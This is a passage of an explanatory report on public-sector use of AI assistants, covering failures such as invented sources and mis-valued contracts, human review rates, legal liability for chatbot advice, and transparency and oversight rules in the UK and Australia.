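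The false match went into the intelligence report, even though looking up a professional football fixture takes about a minute. The force's leadership then gave parliament a wrong explanation of where the error came from, apparently because nobody had recorded the use of Copilot.

### Contracts marked for cancellation

In early 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, used a language model to review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to former soldiers. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025. The software marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could do without them.

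ProPublica's reporters and the experts they consulted found several faults in the instructions and in the way the software used the model:

- It passed the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 1,700 words. Those pages may say little about what the supplier actually does.
- It asked whether the department's own staff could do the work, without giving the model information about what those staff did or had time for.
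- It had the model extract the contract's value, and the model got many of them badly wrong. It put about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands.

The last fault was the easiest to find, since sorting the results by value would have shown more than a thousand identical figures. The other two are worse, because when a model lacks the information to answer a question, its plausible answer looks the same as a good one. For example, a model with no information about a hospital's staff will still generate an answer about whether they could take over a contract.

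ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research. That doesn't prove the model caused the cancellations, because officials may have wanted to end some of those contracts anyway. Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote the code, conceded that it made mistakes. He said he would never recommend acting on its output alone and that staff were supposed to review the contracts it flagged. The department defended its review of contracts as common sense.

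It is not known how carefully anyone checked. Reviewers had an incentive to agree with the model, since they were working to a short deadline under an administration that wanted cuts. A reviewer who looks only at flagged contracts can keep a useful one from being cut but won't notice a wasteful one that the model missed.

### Bad output, unapproved use or missing checks?

Model error alone can't explain why some of these cases went further than others. In a carefully planned pilot, about one in eleven of the asylum tool's summaries were faulty, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT or Copilot was less reliable.

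| Use | Tested for this job first? | What could have exposed the error | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum summaries, pilot | Yes | Comparing each summary with the transcript | Specialists removed 9% |
| Social work notes | Lightly | The recording, or the social worker's memory | False statements in records, with unknown effects |
| Child protection report | No | Reading the report through | The court received it, but the outcome didn't change |
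| Police intelligence report | No | Looking up the fixture | The false match supported a ban on fans |
| Veterans Affairs contracts | No | Sorting by value, reading whole contracts | At least two dozen flagged contracts cancelled |

Unapproved use only partly explains these problems. The Victorian worker acted without permission, and a ban would have kept the family's details away from OpenAI, but an approved model could also have praised the parents for the doll. The contract tool was an official project, and the councils in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study had adopted their note-taking tools openly. Approval helps mainly by giving an organisation the chance to test a tool, train staff and keep a record of what they asked it, and several of these organisations approved a tool without doing much of that.

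Missing checks best explain what went wrong in the three untested cases. A careful reading, a quick search or a sorted spreadsheet would have found the most blatant error in each. Two of the cases did have some human review, since a manager signed the court report and staff were meant to look at the flagged contracts. The asylum pilot's check was stronger because its reviewers' only job was to compare each summary with its source, and they did it before anyone relied on the result.

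This comparison is biased, however, because untested uses become public when something goes wrong, while planned trials get published whatever the result. For every court report like the one in Victoria, there may be hundreds of unapproved drafts that did no harm, and perhaps some harmful ones that no lawyer read. The planned trials also did not check very thoroughly for harm to the people concerned. The asylum pilot, for example, measured time precisely but the soundness of decisions only roughly.

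The cases that came to light also involved errors that could embarrass an organisation because anyone could see them, such as a doll described in two incompatible ways or a match that isn't in any fixture list. Omissions like Gemma's don't attract that attention. If a summary leaves out an older woman's fractured neck and she gets fewer care visits as a result, neither she nor the official who read the summary has any reason to suspect the software.

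## Do officials catch the model's mistakes?

Officials catch some of the model's mistakes, but none of the office assistant trials measured how many they miss. Nearly every trial relied on human review, meaning that officials had to check the model's output before using it. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from asking people whether they noticed errors, which doesn't reveal the errors they missed.

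### "I didn't notice any"

The Department for Business and Trade asked the 300 people who returned usable diaries whether Copilot had ever given them false or misleading information as fact. Of these, 22% said it had, 43% said it hadn't and 11% weren't sure. Another 22% gave no answer, and 3% hadn't used Copilot. Among those who answered yes or no, about a third had noticed a hallucination.

The 43% is the share of people who noticed no hallucinations, which may be higher than the share who received none, because users can only spot a false statement if they know the truth or look it up. If everyone had used Copilot 30 times, 5% of its outputs contained a false statement, and users spotted half of those, 47% of users (0.975 to the power of 30) would have noticed none, which is close to what the department found. But only 21% (0.95 to the power of 30) would have received none. A tool with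 half as many errors, and users who spotted every one, would also produce 47%. The survey result therefore can't be used to separate the tool's accuracy from its users' ability to spot errors.

How many errors people could have seen also depends on what they used Copilot for. Interviewees who only asked it to improve the tone of an email they had already written didn't come across hallucinations, presumably because they had supplied the facts themselves.

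At the Department for Work and Pensions, 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. Someone who was at the meeting can compare the notes with their memory of it, so this is better evidence than a rating of an unfamiliar document. But users also valued Copilot's summaries for catching up after an absence, when they were least able to judge the summaries' accuracy.

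Users there said they consistently reviewed and edited what Copilot produced, and checked unfamiliar material and anything from the web more closely, though they were describing their own diligence to their employer. Some interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade admitted that they didn't check every output, especially if they weren't going to share it. Even a private summary can do damage if an official repeats its mistake in a meeting.

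### Where the checking went

In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, Copilot most often reduced checking time for emails, followed by meeting notes (48% of cases) and proofreading (45%). Slides most often needed extra checking, followed closely by code (29%). People either did no checking or couldn't compare it with their usual checking in 36% of scheduling cases (only five of 14) and 15% of data analysis cases.

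Less checking time could mean that the output was easy to verify or that people had stopped looking closely, and the diaries don't show which. The department's observed sessions are better evidence because the marker scored finished work, after users had made any corrections they wanted. The three Copilot users who analysed data and made slides averaged only 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, although they worked in analysis, finance or project delivery. The exercise used invented data, so they may have cared less about accuracy than they would in a real briefing, but they missed many errors.

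Knowledge of the rules was uneven too. Some users hadn't read the security guidance or thought it didn't apply to their role. Others confused the licensed Copilot with Copilot Chat, a separate product they could also use. Several were so unsure of the rules that they avoided Copilot for work it could safely have done. In interviews, nobody mentioned the disclaimer the department expected on work done with AI, although some people added it during the observed sessions.

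Without a disclaimer, a manager may not know that a model wrote a draft. The Digital Transformation Agency found that 61% of managers who answered its mid-trial survey couldn't confidently identify Copilot's output. The survey measured only confidence, so the other 39% may not have been any better at identifying it.

Most managers can't check everything thoroughly, so they choose where to look based on the mistakes they've learned to expect from their staff. They therefore need to know when a model wrote a document, because its mistakes can be different. A junior official who writes fluently and cites a dozen sources has usually read them, but a model can produce the same page with sources that don't exist. Australian staff were unsure whether they had to disclose their use of Copilot and who was accountable for its output, so managers couldn't count on being told when staff had used it.

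### Five minutes a document

Suppose a team uses a model to draft 100 documents, and ten of the drafts contain a serious error. Reviewers spend five minutes on each document and catch 70% of the errors.

errors left = documents × error rate × (1 − share caught)

That leaves three documents with a serious error (100 × 0.1 × 0.3). Checking takes 500 minutes and finds seven errors, or about 71 minutes per error. It saves time overall if a serious error usually takes longer than that to correct after the document has gone out.

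If the model saves 20 minutes per document before checking, the team saves 2,000 minutes in total and spends a quarter of that time on checking. On documents where the model saves only five minutes, checking uses up the whole saving. The table keeps the saving at 20 minutes and varies the other figures.

| Situation | Drafts with an error | Share caught | Minutes per check | Errors left | Hours saved after checking |
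|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 70% | 5 | 3 | 25 |
| Quick skim | 10 | 40% | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| Line-by-line check | 10 | 95% | 15 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Better model, same checking | 5 | 70% | 5 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Better model, relaxed checking | 5 | 30% | 2 | 3.5 | 30 |

A department that measures only time would prefer the quick skim to the starting case, because the skim saves five more hours and its three extra errors don't appear in the department's figures. The Digital Transformation Agency found that checking and editing took up some of the time Copilot saved, so officials under pressure to show savings have a reason to do less of both.

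The 70% is an assumption, and the share of errors that reviewers catch probably varies a lot by type. They may catch nearly all the wrong dates but hardly any omissions. People also make mistakes when they write without a model, so three errors in 100 documents could be better or worse than the team's previous rate.

### When errors become rare

In the last row of the table, the model makes five errors instead of the ten in the starting case, but more errors reach the reader. This happens whenever the drop in errors leads reviewers to catch fewer than 40% of them.

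There are good reasons to expect officials to catch a smaller share of mistakes as mistakes become rarer. A run of correct answers encourages automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than it needs. Rare errors are also harder to spot. In laboratory versions of airport baggage screening, people miss a larger share of the weapons when very few bags contain one. Checking also becomes less rewarding. If only one document in 100 has a serious error, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each and catches 70% of the errors will find one for every 12 hours of checking. Few people could stay alert for that long, and most managers would stop paying for the checks.

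A more accurate model can still be safer overall. If it makes three or fewer errors per 100 documents, no more errors would remain than in the starting case, even if nobody checked its work. The danger is greatest when a model is accurate enough for people to trust but still makes errors that matter. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot if developers have fixed the obvious ones first.

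The Department for Transport's tests of its consultation tool provide some evidence that officials defer to a model. On three questions, researchers who labelled responses without seeing the tool's answers left out about 18 of every 100 themes it had assigned. On other consultations, researchers who corrected the tool's answers removed only about four of every 100.

Anchoring probably explains part of that gap, but the gap doesn't prove that reviewers missed errors. A reviewer may have overlooked a theme when working alone and rightly accepted it when the tool suggested it.

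The department could measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by adding 50 wrong themes to the tool's answers and counting how many the reviewers remove. If they removed 35, the catch rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reviewers who know that some errors were planted also have a reason to keep reading, which is why Axon plants them in some of its draft police reports.

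The Department for Transport has instead made checking the labels optional, because it thinks staff time is better spent on reviewing the list of themes and reading responses for the final report. That's reasonable for a consultation, where the totals matter more than any one label. Reviewing the list took users an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses they read, ranging from 45 minutes to five hours. One user suggested telling reviewers what the tool tends to get wrong. For example, it sometimes misread whether a comment was positive or negative.

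### Putting a supervisor in the way

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on problems such as debt, housing and benefits, has used a tool called Caddy that makes review hard to skip. Its branch for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford developed Caddy with the UK government's Incubator for AI.

Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* explains how Caddy worked in the pilot. An adviser helping a client typed in a question, and Caddy searched GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance, then drafted an answer with links. A supervisor could edit the draft or add context, and then pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The adviser saw the answer only after the supervisor approved it, as the developers confirm in *Introducing Caddy*. The adviser then explained it to the client in their own words.

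Usually, the person who wants to finish a task also decides how carefully to check it. With Caddy, a supervisor who knows the subject checks each answer, and nothing is sent until they press a button. The buttons also leave a record, so the charity can see how often Caddy's answers fail. Checking a model's draft is an extra step in most office work, but it adds less work here because trainee advisers already took hard questions to a supervisor, who had to research and type the answer.

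The Incubator for AI and the charity tested Caddy in a randomised trial, with results from more than 1,000 calls. Their summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of Caddy's answers could be passed on without revision, and that drafting and approval together took about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as those without it to say they felt confident in their advice. The summary also describes them as one and a half times more likely to resolve the client's problem, but UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that this was also the advisers' own view.

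Accounts of the time saved differ. Stanford Justice Innovation reports that response time fell from ten minutes to four, which is a 60% reduction, not the 50% it states. Newsio (2025) reported that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four, but this is a different measure because a call includes listening to the client.

Supervisors found nothing to change in 80% of answers, but Stanford Justice Innovation also treats that figure as the share that were correct. Suppose supervisors catch 70% of wrong answers and never reject a correct one. If they stop 20 answers in every 100, about 29 must have been wrong, so about nine of the 80 they approved are wrong. Independent experts would have to check a sample of approved answers to find the real figure.

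Even so, supervisors stopped or corrected about one answer in five before an adviser could use it. The team traced many of the failures to vague questions and gaps in the two websites Caddy searched. Such a high failure rate may have helped keep supervisors alert.

During the pilot, a supervisor had to review every answer, which also created a bottleneck. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the charity began considering whether to let experienced advisers do so. It also planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without review. By September 2026, Caddy was in more than 40 offices, and the Incubator for AI's *Building better frontline services* described it as sending answers for human checks "when needed".

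The change may be sensible, because a supervisor's time is better spent on a complicated debt case than on the opening hours of a benefits office. But the results of the original trial don't apply to answers that no supervisor has seen. The tool's safety now depends on how well somebody, or some software, picks out the answers that need checking. The Incubator for AI reports that 90% of advisers approve of Caddy, but their approval doesn't show that its answers are correct, since an adviser who could reliably spot a wrong answer would have had less need to ask.

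### Reports with invented sources

Two official reports cited sources that didn't exist, which should be among the easiest hallucinations to catch. Both reports show how an error can get through several rounds of review when no one is assigned to look for it.

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare claimants. The department had paid A$440,000 for it, according to Newsday (2025). The report cited academic papers that didn't exist and quoted words that weren't in the federal court judgment it named.

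Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. Accounting Times reports that he noticed more than a dozen invented points attributed to his colleagues. He spotted them because he knew the field well enough to doubt that those people had written those things. He then alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025).

Deloitte investigated, admitted using AI and agreed to refund part of the fee. According to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the department put a corrected version on its website in October, on the Friday before a long weekend, with more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes removed. Staff at both Deloitte and the department could have looked these up before publication. Checking 100 references at two minutes each would take less than three and a half hours and cost very little compared with the fee.

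The other report came from Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway that was consulting on a plan to reorganise its schools and kindergartens. On 27 March 2025 two local newspapers, Nordlys and iTromsø, revealed that the plan relied on invented sources. They drew on extensive research by three education researchers at the University of Tromsø, according to an account published by SKUP (2026), a Norwegian organisation for investigative journalism. The municipal director admitted that staff had used AI, the municipality halted the consultation, and the head of the education department resigned, as Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports.

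To find out how much of the plan a model had written, the newspaper then built its own AI detector, which flagged central passages as generic text with no local analysis (iTromsø, 2026). Such detectors can mistake dull human writing for a model's, so the staff's ChatGPT logs are better evidence. After months of appeals, the newspaper won a ruling that Norway's freedom of information law covers these logs. It obtained several hundred pages, which showed that the municipality had poor control over how staff used ChatGPT to write the plan.

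The consultancy PwC investigated and found no grounds for thinking that the invented sources had affected the plan's conclusion, because the municipal council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. That may be right. The earlier decision may also help explain why nobody inside the municipality caught the invented sources, since people have little reason to check the sources behind a conclusion they already accept. Residents who opposed the plan had good reason to check them, but they read the plan only after the municipality published it.

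Requiring someone to open every cited source before publication would have caught the nonexistent sources in both reports. That person would also have to read the sources to catch any real one cited for something it doesn't contain.

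## Who answers when the model is wrong, and who finds out?

In England and the US, a person who loses money by following wrong official advice usually bears the loss, and the same is probably true when the advice comes from a chatbot. Rules for officials make the public body responsible for what its software produces, but that responsibility is internal and doesn't give the citizen a right to compensation. Correcting the error is mostly up to the body that made it, which also controls much of what outsiders can find out.

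### Relying on wrong official advice

English law offers two main routes, one of which is a negligence claim. Since the House of Lords decided *Hedley Byrne v Heller* in 1963, someone who gives careless advice can owe compensation if they took responsibility for it and the other person reasonably relied on it. Public bodies sometimes lose such claims. In the 1990s case *Welton v North Cornwall District Council*, the council had to compensate guest house owners because its food safety inspector had made them do expensive and mostly unnecessary building work. But the inspector had dealt with the owners in person and threatened to close them down. It would be harder to show that a department took responsibility for a chatbot's answer to a stranger.

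The other route is legitimate expectation, a doctrine that lets a court hold a public body to what it told someone. In *MFK Underwriting* (1990), a tax case, the High Court said the taxpayer must have disclosed everything relevant, and the official statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". A chatbot's answer with a reminder to check it would probably fail that test. Even a clear statement can't normally oblige a public body to do what legislation forbids. The citizen can still complain to an ombudsman, who can recommend compensation but can't order it.

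US federal law is harsher. Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder with a disability pension, asked navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an outdated rule, he earned too much, and he lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that wrong advice can't entitle anyone to money that Congress hasn't authorised. Federal law also bars most claims for damages over careless misstatements by government staff.

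New York's courts are nearly as strict with people who rely on the city's mistakes. In 1988 the state's highest court ruled against a developer who had built a 31-storey tower under a permit the city had issued in error, and he eventually had to remove the top 12 storeys. A restaurant owner who followed the chatbot's advice and took workers' tips would have an even weaker case, because the tips belong to the workers and the city's mistake doesn't change their rights.

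The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) warns officials that an organisation in a Canadian case had to pay for its chatbot's bad advice. That description fits *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's chatbot had told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. This is the most encouraging ruling for chatbot users, but it is a weak precedent for a free government service because it was a small claims decision against a company that had sold the passenger a ticket.

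### What a disclaimer changes

The bank in *Hedley Byrne* answered an inquiry about a customer's finances "without responsibility", and those words defeated the claim. Parliament has since limited such disclaimers by both businesses and public authorities. In *Harris v Wyre Forest District Council* (1989), the House of Lords held a council liable for its surveyor's careless valuation of a house, despite the council's disclaimer. The judges thought it unreasonable to expect buyers of modest homes to pay for a second survey.

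It is uncertain how a court would apply that reasoning to a chatbot. Many people who ask about tax or benefits can't afford an adviser, as in *Harris*, but they can read the official guidance for free. In the US a disclaimer changes less, because the federal government has little liability to exclude.

The UK Government's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) warns users about mistakes and tells them that the links under each answer make it "simple to double-check". The best argument for a disclaimer like this is that the user knows the risk and can easily reduce it. If the government had to pay for every mistake, it might also withdraw the service, leaving some people with no help. In *Richmond*, the US Supreme Court similarly worried that agencies facing claims over their mistakes would restrict the information they gave out.

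However, people check an answer when it looks doubtful, and a wrong answer stated confidently may not look doubtful. The government also decides how much to test and when to launch, while users pay for the errors. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a year, 10% of the answers are faulty, and one in 100 of those costs someone £300. Users would lose £300,000 a year. Spending £100,000 on tests that halve the number of faulty answers would save users £150,000, but the department's accounts would show only the £100,000 cost.

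### Why the taxpayer still owes the tax

Tax guidance leaves responsibility with the taxpayer because what each person owes is set by legislation, not by the official who explains it. If wrong advice could cancel a tax bill, two people with identical incomes would owe different amounts depending on whom they asked. Also, usually only the taxpayer knows all the facts, such as a small rental income they never mentioned.

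A wrong answer can be expensive. GOV.UK Chat's answer to the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group would have led the person who gave a house to their sister to ignore the gain. On a gain of £100,000, a higher earner would owe £23,280 plus interest, based on a £3,000 annual allowance and the 24% rate for residential property. A penalty for failing to report the gain could add up to 30% of the tax, or about £7,000. The person might avoid the penalty if the tax authority or a tribunal accepted the chatbot's answer as a reasonable excuse, but they would still owe the tax.

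A fairer compromise seems possible on penalties. US law already requires the Internal Revenue Service to cancel a penalty that results from its own wrong written advice, if the taxpayer asked in writing and gave accurate information. But the law refers to advice from an "officer or employee", so a chatbot's answer may not count. A government could extend that protection to people who relied on its chatbot, while still collecting the tax. They would then need proof of what the chatbot had told them. At present, GOV.UK Chat users who clear their chats to start a new subject lose access to their old questions and answers.

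### What officials have to do

Under the UK Government's playbook, responsibility for any output or decision that AI supports "always rests with the public organisation", even if a supplier built the tool. Each project should have a named senior owner, and staff who use a tool should take responsibility for what they do with its output. Nobody can review each chatbot answer before the user sees it, so the playbook tells teams to maintain human control through testing beforehand and regular checks afterwards.

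The same playbook warned in February 2025 that any chatbot giving generated answers directly to the public would be prone to hallucination and could mislead people about the law. The government launched GOV.UK Chat 15 months later. The warning didn't forbid this, but it means the chatbot's mistakes were foreseeable.

Australia has firmer rules. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* page, version 2.0 of its AI policy took effect on 15 December 2025 and binds most central government bodies, with exemptions for defence and intelligence. The agency's *AI use case impact assessment* sets out the detailed duties. Agencies must first decide whether a use of AI is "in scope", meaning that it meets the policy's criteria. Most of the duties apply only to in-scope uses.

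| | UK playbook | Australian policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Test the product fully, assess data protection risks, set up a way to challenge decisions | Assess in-scope uses at the design stage, then finish the assessment and apply the agreed safeguards |
| After deployment | Check the live tool regularly, let users report errors and get a human review, plan how to switch it off | Monitor the tool, reassess it after any major change, review high-risk uses at least every 12 months |
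| Who sees the results | Mainly the department itself | The agency, and the Digital Transformation Agency for high-risk uses |

Agencies also keep an internal register of in-scope uses, which they must share with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months, according to the APS Academy's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*. The Digital Transformation Agency can then question agencies about the uses listed, but an agency can leave a use off the register if it wrongly decides that the use is out of scope.

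Much of this is new, and agencies have until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing new uses and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones. In a January 2026 statement, a copy of which was published by ANU Cybernetics at the Australian National University, the Department of Social Services, which oversees welfare policy, listed its assessment process as "in development". It expected to finish by 1 December.

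### Does anyone check?

UK departments mostly check their own AI tools. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) explains that the Government Digital Service publishes guidance, while each department applies it and assures its own tools. The guide suggests questions for departments' audit committees to ask, such as who is accountable for AI inside a supplier's product and how managers will decide whether to stop or expand a pilot. A committee can embarrass a careless manager only if its members know enough to recognise a bad answer.

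The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary minutes* (2026) record the first meeting of a panel of independent experts from universities, industry, charities and the public sector. The panel offers practical advice, but a body that inspected live tools and could suspend them would be a much stronger check.

Australia's new AI Review Committee will review individual tools, but its advice isn't binding. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced it in June with six members, all from government, including the privacy commissioner and the head of the country's AI Safety Institute. The committee advises on high-risk uses before deployment. It also advises on serious incidents, but only after the agency concerned has finished its own response, so it can draw lessons from an incident but has little chance to limit the damage.

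The rules also leave a gap between the uses agencies must report and those the committee covers. An agency must report a use to the Digital Transformation Agency if its *inherent* risk is high, meaning the risk before any safeguards. The committee's remit covers uses whose *residual* risk is high, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. For example, an agency that wants a model to summarise applications for disability support might rate the inherent risk as high, require an official to check each summary, and then rate the residual risk as medium. The committee wouldn't need to see the tool unless the agency considered it especially sensitive, complex or novel. But the medium rating depends on how many errors the official catches, which agencies rarely measure.

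The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, a timetable for the government's AI plan, schedules the committee to review one or two projects by late 2026 and all high-risk cases by early 2027. Johnson (2026) reported in February that the government had scrapped an earlier promise of an AI advisory body.

Every agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer from its existing senior leaders by July 2026, according to the Department of Finance's *Establishing Chief AI Officers for the APS*. These officers' main job is to drive AI adoption, while a separate accountable official receives the reports on high-risk uses. Keeping the jobs apart is sensible because someone whose success depends on more staff using AI has a reason to play down its faults.

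### What the Redbox record contains

The UK government discloses the tools it uses mainly through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing them. It publishes the completed records online, including one for the version of Redbox that the Department for Business and Trade ran for its staff.

That record names the chief data officer as responsible for the tool and identifies the model that generated the answers. It also states that contractors from 6point6, part of Accenture, made up less than half of the development team. According to the record, people made the decisions, but Redbox's summaries could influence them. It lists inaccurate or biased output as a risk, and the main safeguard it describes is users catching the errors.

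The department's record on Redbox is useful to a journalist who wants to know whom to ask, or to another department thinking of buying something similar. It is much less useful for judging whether Redbox worked, because it gives no error rate for the department's own documents. Under "Appeals and review", the record describes how staff can send feedback to the developers, but it gives no route for a company or citizen whose case Redbox might have summarised badly. The department published the record in October 2025, more than six months after the trial officially ended.

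Departments can also withhold details that might help criminals, harm a company's commercial interests or let people game a system, according to the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. Some of this is necessary, because a fraud detection system would be of little use if its record explained how to evade detection.

### 125 records, out of how many tools?

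Records appeared slowly until the government made them mandatory for central departments. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in government blog, counted 59 records in May 2025. Departments had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months and six in the two and a half years before that. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who worked on the rollout, told the Open Government Partnership that teams who agreed in a meeting wouldn't necessarily submit their records immediately.

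By April 2026 the total was 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an unofficial and undated collection, has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

These figures don't measure what share of the tools in use has a record. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that departments met their target of publishing records for all the in-scope tools they had identified, and that this gives "a full picture" of central government. But the target covered only tools identified by March 2025 and left out arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that work at some distance from ministers. The rule requiring records is also aimed at tools that deal directly with members of the public or significantly influence decisions about them, so an assistant that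 thousands of officials use to draft emails may not need a record.

Even counting the tools would be difficult. The National Audit Office notes that suppliers now build AI into ordinary software as a background function, sometimes without users noticing. In its playbook, the UK Government tells organisations to keep an inventory of all their AI systems, so it could at least count the systems listed and publish the total beside the number of records.

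### Are prompts public records?

UK freedom of information law covers recorded information that a public body holds in any form, which can include what an official typed into a chatbot. In March 2025 New Scientist magazine used the law to obtain ChatGPT logs from Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, after limiting its request to his official use. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant.

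The questions were harmless, and an official might have answered them much as ChatGPT did. The release matters more as an example, because similar logs could show that a minister had taken an argument from a model without telling anyone. The Norwegian newspaper that investigated Tromsø's school plan needed such logs to answer this kind of question, and fought for months to get them.

A right to see records is of little use if nobody keeps them. The Department for Business and Trade stored a copy of every Redbox interaction in a secure database, which approved staff could search. In the central version, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept what users entered for 30 days, and even administrators could not see it. If an official used Redbox for a briefing on 15 April and someone asked on 1 June how a false figure had got into it, the first department could search its records,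 but the second would have deleted the official's entries in mid-May. It would then have to rely on any copy the official had saved.

Keeping prompts only briefly protects staff and anyone whose details they paste in by mistake. The Department for Business and Trade recognised that a person's interactions over time might identify them, and people may avoid asking a basic question if a reporter could read it later. But the UK Government tells teams in its playbook to log all prompts and audit them for attacks, which is hard to reconcile with a system whose administrators can't read them. A department could keep prompts used in formal decisions for as long as the rest of the file and delete the others quickly.

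Staff need to know which rule applies before they write a prompt. In Australia's Copilot trial, some were unsure whether prompts and outputs counted as official records that the public could request. Meeting transcripts are especially awkward because they include half-formed suggestions that everyone rejected, whereas minutes normally record decisions.

### How the findings came out

Governments published most of the trial results themselves, including some unflattering ones such as the Home Office's 9% failure rate for asylum summaries. Failures outside planned trials usually became public because somebody else asked about them, noticed them or leaked them.

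| Finding | How it became public |
|---|---|
| Australian regulator's poor results for AI summaries | An answer to a Senate committee |
| New York chatbot's illegal advice | Reporters tested it, and auditors later examined it |
| ChatGPT in a Victorian child protection report | A department lawyer noticed, and the privacy regulator investigated |
| Faulty review of Veterans Affairs contracts | ProPublica obtained the code |
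| Copilot's invented football match | The chief constable corrected his evidence to MPs |
| Invented references in Deloitte's report | An academic recognised colleagues' names |

Several of these cases came to light partly by luck. The Australian regulator finished its test on 16 February 2024, and the Senate set up its committee on AI on 26 March (Australian Government, 2026). The regulator disclosed the results in reply to a question from that committee. Without the inquiry, the best-known government test of AI summaries might never have become public.

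Transparency records would have helped in few of these cases. A record can show that a tool exists, but the Victorian worker and the West Midlands force were using general products that nobody had registered for the job. New York had already announced its chatbot, and reporters found its errors by questioning it themselves, which outsiders can't do with a tool that only officials use.

None of the findings in the table came from a citizen who discovered that a model had misled them or misdescribed their case. The playbook acknowledges that people may not realise AI has harmed them, which limits what any complaints process can achieve. When a team finds that its chatbot has been misstating a rule, the team can correct future answers, but people who received the wrong one will go on believing it unless someone tells them. If the chatbot is in an app with registered users, the government could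 send those people a correction through the app, provided it keeps enough of a record to identify them.

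## Do results from older assistants apply to more capable systems?

Findings on how officials and departments behave are more likely to still apply to more capable systems, because a better model doesn't change who volunteers for a trial or whether anyone measures waiting times. Findings on what models get wrong are probably out of date, because most published trials tested models from 2024 or earlier. Neither set of findings covers agents, which are language models that take actions, such as filling in forms or changing records, as well as writing text.

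### How old the evidence is

The table shows how long the results of four UK trials took to be published. The publication date for the cross-government trial comes from IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*.

| Trial | Dates | Published | Months from end of trial to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government, Copilot | September to December 2024 | June 2025 | 6 |
| Department for Business and Trade, Copilot | October to December 2024 | August 2025 | 8 |
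| Department for Work and Pensions, Copilot | October 2024 to March 2025 | January 2026 | 10 |
| Department for Business and Trade, Redbox | December 2024 to March 2025 | September 2026 | 18 |

The Department for Business and Trade's *Understanding the evaluation’s role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025) shows that the department was already evaluating both Copilot and Redbox in April 2025, so the longest delay, which was for Redbox, wasn't due to a late start. The department published the Copilot results four months later, but the Redbox results took 17 months. By then the central version of Redbox had closed, and the government had replaced the department with a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Redbox trial had used Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024, so the model was two and a half years old when the evaluation came out.

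Such delays matter because departments run these trials partly to decide what to buy. The Department for Work and Pensions said in *An evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft Copilot 365 trial* that it wanted evidence for future decisions on investment, training and policy. Anyone using the results in 2026 was deciding about a different version of Copilot. More rigorous research can add to the delay, since a year-long randomised trial would give stronger evidence but about an even older model.

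Leading models have improved greatly since these trials. The model that summarised submissions for Australia's financial regulator in early 2024 could take in about 3,000 words at once. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, took 24 days to turn a mathematical proof of about 15,000 pages into a form a computer could check, and exposed errors in the published arguments. Models have improved as much at programming. In the UK's coding trial, staff used only 15% of the generated code without editing it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days.

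These results don't carry over directly to office work, because a computer can check a proof or run a program's tests but has no comparable way to check whether a briefing left out the point a minister needed. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that Copilot still can't do a task it failed in 2024.

### What newer models probably do better

The findings about poor spreadsheets and slides are likely to go out of date fastest. Copilot users did badly at both when the Department for Business and Trade observed them, and chatbot users at the Central Bank of Ireland did worse at data analysis than colleagues with Excel. Models have since become much better at writing code, and a model can add up a column by writing a short program instead of predicting the total.

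The poor summaries in the Australian regulator's test are also a bad guide to current models, which can read a whole submission at once. Accuracy can rise quickly even on questions about official rules, as GOV.UK Chat's did between its first benchmark and its pilots. But part of that rise came from better search and instructions, which another department wouldn't get just by switching models.

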